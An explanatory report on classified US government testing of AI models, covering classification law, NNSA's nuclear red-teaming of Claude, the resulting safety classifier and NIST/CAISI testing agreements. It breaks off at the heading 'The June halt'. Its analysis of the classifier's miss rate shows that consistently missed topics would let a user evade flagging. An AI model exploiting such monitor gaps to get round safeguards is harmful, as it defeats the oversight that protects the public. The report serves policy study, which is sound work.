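# Classified government tests of AI models: why results are kept secret, how secrecy divides knowledge, and how declassification and cleared outside experts could help

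## What makes an AI test result secret, and how secrecy divides knowledge

Governments evaluate advanced AI models for abilities that matter to national security, mainly hacking and helping with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the United States, some of this work is classified, which means officials have formally marked the information secret because its release could damage national security. Classification keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would use it, but it also leaves AI developers, other agencies, allied governments, researchers and the public with different pieces of what is known about the same model.

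Suppose a government team is testing a model three weeks before its planned release. The developer has lent a version with most of its safeguards removed (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests). On the fourth day, the model breaks into a copy of the control software that several water utilities run, through a flaw nobody has reported. The team must decide whom to tell, and anyone it tells could leak the finding. The developer could retrain the model or delay its release. The software's maker could fix the flaw, and the agency that protects civilian infrastructure could warn the utilities. An ally testing the same model would want to know where to look. Intelligence officers may already know of the flaw and be using it abroad, in which case they would want it kept secret.

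Evaluations often begin inside agencies that handle classified information because the expertise is there. When Anthropic let the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) test its Claude models for nuclear risks, NNSA official Wendin Smith called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). Someone who has never seen a weapon design can't reliably tell a dangerous answer from a plausible wrong one. The people best able to judge a model's answers therefore already work with secret information, and their judgments tend to become secret too.

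### How the US government classifies information

Most of the rules come from a presidential order, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed and which remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a unit of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government. In ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director named the order as the source of the rules. ISOO notices up to November 4, 2026 include no replacement.

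The order has three levels, which depend on the harm a leak could do: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official may classify something only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority". The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, as do officials who received it from them in writing.
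- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced or commissioned it.
- The subject falls into one of eight categories. Weapons of mass destruction, intelligence methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure probably cover most of what an AI evaluation could turn up.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

An official who has significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified. Officials may not classify information to hide errors or lawbreaking, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency that botched an AI evaluation might be tempted to classify the results for any of these reasons.

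Agencies differ most over what counts as damage. *Secrecy in U.S. National Security* (Bruce, Beaghley and Jameson, 2018), a RAND study that drew on interviews with current and former officials, found that the order does not explain in detail how to determine damage. Each agency decides for itself, and the results vary, sometimes within a single agency. One office could therefore classify a model's score on a hacking test as Secret while another left a similar score unclassified, without either breaking a rule.

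Most people who put secrecy markings on documents are applying a decision someone else made. Anyone who quotes or summarizes a classified report has to carry its markings over into the new document, a practice called derivative classification. Once an official classifies a test score, every briefing and email that repeats the score is classified too. Someone has to write a separate unclassified summary before people without clearance can learn the result.

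A developer's own test results usually fall outside the order, because the government neither owns nor controls them. But when a government contractor, licensee or grantee originates information that seems to need classification, it must protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Large AI developers also sell to the government, so it isn't always clear which of their results fall outside the order.

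### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official must first decide to classify, new information that fits this definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's Director of the Office of Classification rules on it.

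Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that it could apply to AI models, relying mainly on a 1979 case. The writer Howard Morland had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and public material, for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued, arguing that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together, and a judge blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that assembles a bomb design from public sources may be communicating Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can extract such a design from a model's published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the weights themselves might be born secret.

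That reading is plausible but far from settled. A preliminary injunction from one trial court binds no other court, and the Energy Department's rules are less automatic than the doctrine's name suggests. eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are related nuclear categories) allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must decide in writing and may not delegate the decision, and the department must announce in the Federal Register that a decision has been made.

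Under the same rules, officials start by presuming that basic physics, generic weapons effects and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical production steps are secret. A tester questioning a model about bombs could move from topics presumed open to topics presumed secret within a single conversation.

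### Who may see a secret

Under the White House's 2009 order, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know to see classified information. A clearance is the government's decision that the person is eligible for secrets up to a stated level. A need-to-know means that a specific task requires this particular information, so a Top Secret clearance alone gives access to very little. For information under exceptional threat, a few senior officials may also create a "special access program" with stricter entry rules and a short list of members.

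Staff are also restricted to reading and discussing classified material in approved rooms and on approved networks. In a March notice, ISOO (2026) told agencies that staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any other environment not accredited for classified information. Frontier models normally run in such environments, so before testers can put a secret question to a model, someone has to install a copy on an accredited network, which takes money, time and the developer's cooperation. The caution also has a technical basis, because a secret question saved in a developer's logs could end up in training data. Fortune (2026) described the risk that outsiders with the right prompts could make a model reveal confidential files it had seen in training.

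### Which parts of a test deserve secrecy

Officials can separately keep secret several parts of an evaluation: the questions or tasks, the method of drawing out the model's ability, the threshold (the score or finding at which officials treat a model as dangerous enough to need special handling), the score, and the fact that the test took place. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

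The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A good question about making a weapon can reveal part of the method, and the answer key can reveal the rest. Together they also show how much the government knows and which steps it considers difficult. Hacking tests can also reveal software flaws that are still secret. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said the company would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market to build the test responsibly. An intelligence agency may have its own stock of flaws, and a flaw loses most of its value to the agency once the software's maker learns of it and fixes it. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever'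 he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a former official put "blowing up cyber exploits" first among the harms of careless declassification.

Testers also hide questions because developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. This risk is a good reason to keep a test private but a weak reason to classify it. Access controls and a contract would be enough to protect the questions, and an official who wanted to classify them for this reason alone would still have to explain how a spoiled test damages national security.

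The method matters because capability and behavior differ. A model that refuses a plain request may comply after a particular sequence of prompts, after some extra training, or when it has the right software tools and a thousand attempts. If the model is already on sale, publishing the method shows attackers how to do the same. This reason for secrecy is strong until the developer fixes the weakness, and weaker afterward. It never justifies withholding the method from the developer, who needs it to make the fix.

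It is harder to judge whether thresholds should be secret. In June 2026, White House Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability. Models that pass a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", a term the order doesn't publicly define, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, and publishing the exact threshold might reveal something about what the government's own hackers can do. But developers can't plan for a threshold they don't know. Officials could publish a description in words, for instance that a model can break into a defended company network unaided, which would reveal little to adversaries, and keep the exact calibration secret.

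The case for keeping scores secret depends on how detailed they are. One overall grade reveals almost nothing about the questions, but a breakdown by task shows an attacker which model to use or steal, and for what. A breakdown may also fall under the rule on compilations, which lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that no single fact reveals and that itself qualifies for secrecy. The government made the same kind of argument against *The Progressive*. For example, a table might list forty steps toward a weapon and mark those where officials thought a model's help made a difference. Each row might be harmless on its own, but the table would still reveal which steps officials consider hard. This reason for secrecy has no obvious limit, because a nervous reviewer can imagine a revealing combination for nearly any set of facts. Scores also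 go out of date quickly. When an official can't name an earlier date for declassification, the default term is ten years, and few people will care about a 2026 model in 2036.

The case for secrecy is weakest for the fact that a test took place. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to national security testing by the US government, and the agreements were public. The government might need to hide a test that responds to a specific threat if an adversary doesn't know the government has noticed that threat. Disclosing a test can also reveal that an unannounced model exists, though that is the developer's secret rather than the government's.

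### Trade secrets are a different thing

Developers keep model weights, training methods, release dates and unflattering internal results confidential for commercial reasons, but this information isn't classified. Contracts and trade secret law protect it, and nobody needs a security clearance to see it. The company decides who has access and can publish it at any time. With classified information, the government makes those decisions, and a developer that learns a classified fact about its own model is not allowed to repeat it.

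Evaluators have confidential material even when nothing is classified. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testing works only if model owners and outside evaluators can both protect their information, and that current methods are especially poor at protecting the evaluators. A developer that runs a test on its own computers can read the questions.

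In practice, the two kinds of secrecy get mixed up. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish its voluntary framework for working with developers under the June order. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, but it only lacks a requirement to publish the framework, which was to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Outsiders see neither, but officials could release an unclassified framework without declassifying anything.

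### How silos form

An information silo is knowledge that one institution holds and that is inaccessible to others who could use or correct it. A silo can form without anyone intending it. In the water-utility example, the team writes up its finding, and an official marks it Secret because it describes a vulnerability in infrastructure. Under derivative classification, everything the team writes about the finding must then carry the same marking.

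The next barrier lies between cleared people. Suppose an official at another agency, with the same level of clearance, is testing a rival model for the same ability. That official has no recognized need-to-know for the first team's project and may not know it exists. If the flaw belongs to a special access program, the official must also be admitted to that program. The rules on sharing are looser than their reputation suggests. Under the White House's 2009 order, an agency that receives another's secret may pass it to a third agency without asking, provided the readers qualify and the originating agency hasn't marked the document to require its consent. But someone has to think of sending it, and the person who knows of the finding often can't ask around to learn who would want it.

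Secrecy also affects the developer, where most of the engineers who could repair the model have no clearance. A cleared executive may hear in a secure room that the model "showed a concerning capability" but be unable to pass on the prompts, the transcript or the name of the software. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government testers, recommends that evaluators give enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The engineers have far less than that, so they have to guess what to fix. They may block too much, or fix something else, and the testers will find the same ability in the next version.

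Secrecy also lets ordinary mistakes in evaluations last longer. An answer key may contain an error, software may record a tool crash as a failure by the model, or testers may stop after ten attempts when the eleventh would have worked. Rival researchers can rerun a public test and report such errors, but only the few people with access can rerun a secret one, and they are often the people who built it. Someone who holds the information may formally challenge its classification, but that doesn't correct a wrong answer key, and people outside don't know what there is to challenge.

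Separate agencies also pay for the same work, since each needs difficult tasks, specialists to grade the answers and a secure place to run the model. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standardized AI test methods "at appropriate classification levels", for publication "where appropriate". Common methods should save effort and make results comparable across agencies, but they won't make agencies share those results.

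Finally, outsiders can't check the decisions that rest on the tests. The Cato Institute (2026) observed that when officials approve or block a model on secret grounds, people can suspect favoritism or an overlooked flaw. It accepted that details useful to attackers should stay classified. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Morning Dispatch that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), five Democratic senators also had to ask the administration, in a letter on August 3, how it would decide that a model is a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The administration could answer these questions without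 explaining how to carry out an attack. The senators wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

### Two teams and one danger

When institutions don't share test results, one can miss a danger that another has found. In an invented example, two teams at different institutions test the same dangerous model, and each has a probability of 0.2 of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Teams that share their findings therefore miss the danger one time in 25. If they don't share, each institution relies on its own result and misses the danger one time in five, so the other team's test does not reduce its risk.

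Assuming independence is optimistic, because two teams that rely on the same public tasks, or give up after the same number of attempts, will tend to miss the same things. If *p* is each team's chance of a miss and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Correlation of errors | Both teams miss the danger | Only one team finds it |
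|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows the probability that one institution knows of the danger while the other believes the model is safe. If their errors are independent, this happens in nearly a third of cases, and sharing results would correct the mistaken institution every time. At a correlation of 0.5, sharing cuts the chance of a miss only from 0.20 to 0.12. If the institutions always miss the same dangers, sharing doesn't help.

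Agreeing on questions and methods beforehand makes the teams' tests more correlated, so they should get most of the benefit if they work separately and compare findings afterward. A classified test with unpublished tasks and unusual experts is probably less correlated with a developer's own tests than another public benchmark would be. This makes its findings especially valuable to the developer, who is often not allowed to see them.

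Sharing has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Each new reader could leak the information, and false alarms add up. If two teams each have an independent 0.1 probability of wrongly flagging a safe model, institutions that act on either team's warning will hold back a safe model with probability 0.19. To tell a real warning from a false one, they need to see the evidence behind it, not just the verdict.

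The harm a silo does therefore depends on the details of the test, most of which can be found by asking four questions. Did the secrecy cover the questions, the method, the threshold, the score, or the test's existence? Who could see the secret information? What information failed to reach which people or institutions, and could they have used it? What did the government or the developer eventually release?

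## Nuclear weapons tests of Claude with the US Department of Energy

Officials have less choice about secrecy when they test AI models for nuclear weapons risks than for any other danger. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The agency has kept its questions and nearly all its findings secret, but it shared a list of warning signs with Anthropic, which used it to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations.

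### Why Anthropic can't grade the answers

A tester who asks a model about nuclear weapons needs to know the right answer to grade the reply. Many of the right answers are Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that US law treats as secret from the moment it exists. A retired weapons designer hired by Anthropic couldn't lawfully tell colleagues which of Claude's replies were correct, because confirming a correct guess reveals the secret. Without those answers, the company could only compare the replies with open literature. It would catch a model that repeats published facts but miss the worse case, in which the model has worked out something unpublished.

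If Zhang and Henderson's "born secret" argument is right, Claude's replies might be secret too. A transcript on Anthropic's computers wouldn't become secret unless the Energy Department's leaders ruled that it was. But an engineer who asked Claude for a weapon design to test whether it would comply could end up with a document that nobody at the company could judge or would know how to store.

A developer can do much more in biology, where it has its own graders. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report published with the model) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that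 anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable. It considered the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Readers can dispute the fivefold threshold or object that the groups were small.

The same card covers nuclear risk in one paragraph. Anthropic runs no nuclear risk tests of its own, doesn't publish NNSA's results, and receives "only high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. The card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeats the paragraph almost word for word.

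### How NNSA ran the tests

In April 2024, NNSA staff began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, questioning it to try to make it do what it shouldn't. According to Axios, they worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that no frontier model had run in one before. The company used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. According to Anthropic's system cards, its formal partnership with the NNSA began in February 2024, so the agreement probably came two months before the first tests.

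By November 2024 the program had moved on to testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had already released that model in June, so a bad result could still have led to a fix but could not have delayed the release.

Running Claude inside the government's environment kept Anthropic from seeing the questions and probably also from helping. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* quotes Anthropic's staff on an earlier audit by the testing group now called METR. After reading the final report, the staff realized that METR could have found more concerning behavior if they had known its methods and helped. NNSA's specialists know weapons, but they may not have known how best to get answers from a language model. If they asked plain questions and Claude refused, a low score would be weak evidence of what it knew. Anthropic hasn't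 said whether the specialists had a version without safeguards, or what the "high-level metrics" contain. They could be a grade for each topic or a single verdict.

### From secret findings to a filter

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began working on safeguards. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, they did this without exchanging their secrets. NNSA listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team. Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email.

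Testing the classifier was harder, because NNSA couldn't share its secret questions and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' chats. NNSA therefore supplied some example prompts. Anthropic used them to generate artificial prompts, some harmful and some benign, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

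In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts. The other 5.2% passed as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted. The classifier flagged none of the benign prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

These figures also imply how many of the test prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate times the share of harmful prompts, which must be about 73%. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones, with about 11 misses. Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80.

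That 1% false-positive rate would matter a great deal in real use, where dangerous conversations are rare. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine. A person or another tool would have to separate the genuine flags from the false ones.

The effect of the missed 5.2% depends on whether the misses are random. If they are, a person who asks three dangerous questions in separate conversations has about one chance in 7,000 of never being flagged. If the classifier always misses a particular topic, that person can keep asking about it without ever being flagged. Secrecy makes consistent misses of this kind more likely. NNSA may have left the most sensitive topics off the list, and because Anthropic built the test from NNSA's examples, the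 test could have the same gaps. The agency could check by running the classifier against secret prompts on its own network, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention this.

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about recent events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, supplied enough context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because they were typing deliberately alarming prompts, much like those in the test, and a real spy would presumably be more careful.

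Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well in real use but gave no count of flags, false alarms or genuine attempts. These totals would reveal nothing about how a weapon works, so nuclear secrecy is a poor explanation for omitting them.

### Other developers, and the order of February 2026

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other developers could easily implement the tool. But Anthropic described a blueprint for use "in partnership with NNSA", so another company would probably need the agency's help to obtain the indicators or keep them current, which may be harder than implementing the software. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum consults outside specialists in nuclear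 security, nonproliferation and disarmament, and releases material only after experts have reviewed it. A filter like this also works only where the developer controls the service, because anyone who downloads a model with published weights can run it without one.

A dispute over military use of Claude, largely unrelated to nuclear testing, then affected the partnership. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted lawful use. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts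 and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

It isn't clear how that review ended, or whether officials counted testing Claude as using it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 summarizes the company's risk findings under autonomy and chemical and biological weapons, with no nuclear heading. This is weak evidence that testing stopped, because the summary follows the thresholds in the company's own policies. If NNSA did stop, Anthropic would have had no nuclear testing of its own to replace it. The classifier could have kept running, but nobody could have told the company which warning signs were missing from it.

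### What outsiders can't check

Experts outside the partnership can't tell whether Claude ever gave dangerous help. Its answers may have alarmed the testers, or they may have contained nothing beyond what is in a textbook, and NNSA wanted a filter as a precaution. The testers may also have found little because they didn't test Claude thoroughly enough. Any of these could have led NNSA and Anthropic to announce the same filter. A skeptic can add that no chatbot supplies plutonium or enriched uranium, and that obtaining the material is usually considered the hardest part of making a bomb.

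The best argument against publishing results is that a graded transcript would confirm which answers were right. This is convincing for transcripts and detailed scores, but less so for a one-line verdict on whether a model offered help beyond open sources. Even a verdict could cause trouble if NNSA published only some of them. If it announced that nine models were harmless and then made no announcement about the tenth, people would conclude that the tenth was dangerous. The agency would need to publish a verdict on every model or on none, and publishing every verdict would sometimes draw attention to a dangerous model that is already on sale.

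AI researchers have different doubts. They would want to know which version of Claude NNSA tested, whether it had safeguards, how many attempts the testers made and how much help they had from people who know language models. NNSA could probably answer most of these questions without revealing anything about weapons.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* finds it a compelling argument that evaluations should be open so that others can judge their quality, but says that openness is a matter of degree. Tests that depend on national security information could stay private while others are more open, and an accreditation body could vouch for the evaluators. Accreditation might suit NNSA because few people doubt its knowledge of weapons, and an outside body could assess its skill at AI testing by watching it run a harmless exercise.

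CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, viewed the arrangement more favorably. It cited NNSA's work with Anthropic as an example of a working partnership and wanted the government to contribute more of its expertise. In the same post, it warned that excessive government secrecy about frontier AI could cause international mistrust and asked developers to publish enough evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions. Anthropic's single paragraph on nuclear risk provides much less evidence than CSET asked for.

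The tests also raise a question of independence, because NNSA supplied the indicators and example prompts and then validated the results. Its staff were the obvious people to do all three, but any blind spot they had at the start would also have affected the validation.

### Hiding the questions and the model at the same time

The evaluator and the developer each want to keep private some information that the other needs. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls this a mutual privacy problem.

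In the nuclear tests, Anthropic and NNSA each protect information that the other could use. Anthropic guards Claude's weights and its users' conversations, but NNSA has to run the model and would learn most about the filter from real conversations. Anthropic needs to know which replies were dangerous and why, but NNSA guards its questions and answer keys.

Outside evaluators usually test a model on the developer's servers, so they have to trust the developer not to record their questions. Some developers promise certain customers that they retain no data, but evaluators have no good way to verify that. For this reason, the makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than their fully private one.

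Two technical approaches might replace some of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove that a particular model earned a particular score without revealing the weights. The proposals the paper reviewed in early 2025 protected only the developer, and the developer could still see the whole test. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read it. In principle, it could hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator.

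| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | Who can see the model's inner workings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | Evaluator, and the developer if it keeps logs | Developer | The evaluator can't verify a promise not to log |
| Copy on a government network | Evaluator | Developer, and possibly the network's operator | Costly to install, and the developer can't easily help |
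| Neutral intermediary | Evaluator and intermediary | Developer and intermediary | Both sides must trust the intermediary, which would need clearances for nuclear work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Evaluator and developer, in the 2025 proposals | Developer | Doesn't yet protect the questions |
| Secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer; in an early demonstration the evaluator also saw the architecture | The demonstration handled only benchmarks |

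Of these options, only a copy of the model on a government network looks practical today for secret nuclear questions. An enclave on a developer's premises would first need accreditation for classified information, and a demonstration limited to simple benchmarks falls far short of that. Red-teaming is also harder to isolate than a benchmark, because a person has to read each reply before deciding what to ask next.

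Even a perfect enclave would return only a score, and Anthropic's engineers would have to guess what to fix. NNSA avoided this problem by having people who knew the secrets write guidance without revealing them. No cryptographic method does this work, which takes judgment and a good deal of staff time.

### Chemical and biological tests with classified data

The government planned a broader version of this work in 2024. The Departments of Energy and Commerce divided the testing of AI models between them in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), signed that July and August. Commerce acted through its standards agency, NIST, and NIST's testing center, the US AI Safety Institute.

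The Department of Energy would lead all nuclear and radiological evaluations and would also evaluate chemical and biological threats before and after a model's release. Its work in both areas would include classified and unclassified evaluations. The Department of Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations of a wider range of dangers, including chemical and biological threats, hacking and loss of control. It would also negotiate access to developers' models for both departments. In its announcement, the Department of Energy named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus. The TRAINS taskforce, which the Department of Energy publicized soon afterward, brought more agencies into the testing.

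This division makes sense, because Energy has the secret data and the national laboratories, while the institute was built to deal with AI companies. It also separates the people who negotiate access from some of the results. Energy intended to brief Commerce staff on classified conclusions only "as necessary and appropriate", and only if they had clearances and a need-to-know. A negotiator without that briefing might not know why the laboratories wanted a version of the model without safeguards, or why they needed another month with it.

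The agreement created no legal obligations and committed no money or staff, and either department could leave with 30 days' notice. The departments expected their coordinators to meet at least once a year, and perhaps much more often. One meeting a year would be very little when developers release new models every few months. The departments also promised to work on privacy-enhancing technologies. The announcement described these as protecting personal and commercial data, so they were aimed mainly at the developer's half of the privacy problem.

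At first, Anthropic depended on others for chemistry almost as much as for nuclear weapons. The Claude Opus 4 system card from 2025 reported no chemical tests by the company and relied partly on analysis by the British and American institutes. A classified finding from an Energy Department laboratory might therefore have had to pass through cleared Commerce Department staff before reaching Anthropic's engineers, and could have lost detail at each step.

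By June 2026 Anthropic was testing chemical risks itself. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model, three used only the internet, and outside specialists graded their work. The card also lists where the model helped most and where it made errors. Anthropic could do this because enough chemists outside government can judge the answers.

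## The US testing center at NIST: joint tests with security agencies and the halt on public reports

The Energy Department took charge of the nuclear tests, while a small center at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, took on dealings with AI companies. The center was meant to be the more open part of the system. Its staff lead the government's unclassified tests, and until June 2026 they published some of the results on NIST's website. That month, White House officials told the center to stop issuing public reports. It kept publishing assessments of Chinese models, more often than before, but NIST's website has no new report devoted to an American model.

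The center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean the center now works only on systems smarter than people.

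### A civilian center among security agencies

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that divided model testing between the civilian institute and agencies that do classified work. The institute became the main contact for developers who volunteered their models and would run unclassified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, would build classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department would run classified tests for nuclear and radiological dangers. If a test showed that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer.

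Besides testing models, the institute therefore needed someone with a clearance to turn the NSA's secret findings into advice that engineers without one were allowed to hear, much as NNSA's specialists did for Anthropic with their list of warning signs.

A month later the institute set up a taskforce to carry out the memorandum, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it and these agencies joined at the start:

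- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health

The members agreed to contribute specialists and equipment, design tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. This work would cover nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

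A standing group like this removes one cause of silos, because an official who is testing a model for some danger can find out who else is testing for it. The need-to-know rule still applies, so a pathogen specialist from the National Institutes of Health gains no right to see the results of the NSA's hacking tests by sitting on the same taskforce. NIST's announcement included no rule about what members must share. How much TRAINS improves on the separate teams described earlier depends on what its members choose to tell each other, which outsiders can't see.

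### What developers hand over

Five developers have made testing agreements with the center. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said that CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, a 2025 policy document. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

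The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The results can depend on whether developers remove only the filters around the model or also the refusals trained into it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, CAISI tested three American models for comparison, with the filters off but the trained refusals still active. These models' scores may therefore understate what they could do for someone who stole their weights and trained the refusals away.

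The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so agencies can ask questions that they couldn't send to a developer's servers. Specialists from other agencies may join an evaluation and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI described the benefit to developers as "voluntary product improvements". Developers decide what to do with the information they get about their models, and the announcement doesn't require them to fix a problem or tell customers about it.

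By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's pages show only five public reports. Two were joint reports with the British institute on American models, in late 2024, and three later ones covered Chinese models. One of the later reports covered several models from the developer DeepSeek, but even if each model counts as a separate evaluation, more than 30 evaluations had probably produced no public report. Even before the halt on public reports, most of the center's results were going only to developers and other agencies.

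Developers could publish the findings themselves, in the system cards that accompany new models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both cards listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute, and neither listed any from CAISI. The article took this as a sign that the British testers were better at finding problems. That may be right, since the UK institute has far more money and staff. But CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities and reported them only to other agencies, or to the developers on condition that they keep them confidential, and readers can't tell from the cards whether it did.

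In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. News of the agreements was already public, so the removal kept very little secret, but it made it harder for outsiders to look up the terms on which developers were lending their models.

### The June halt

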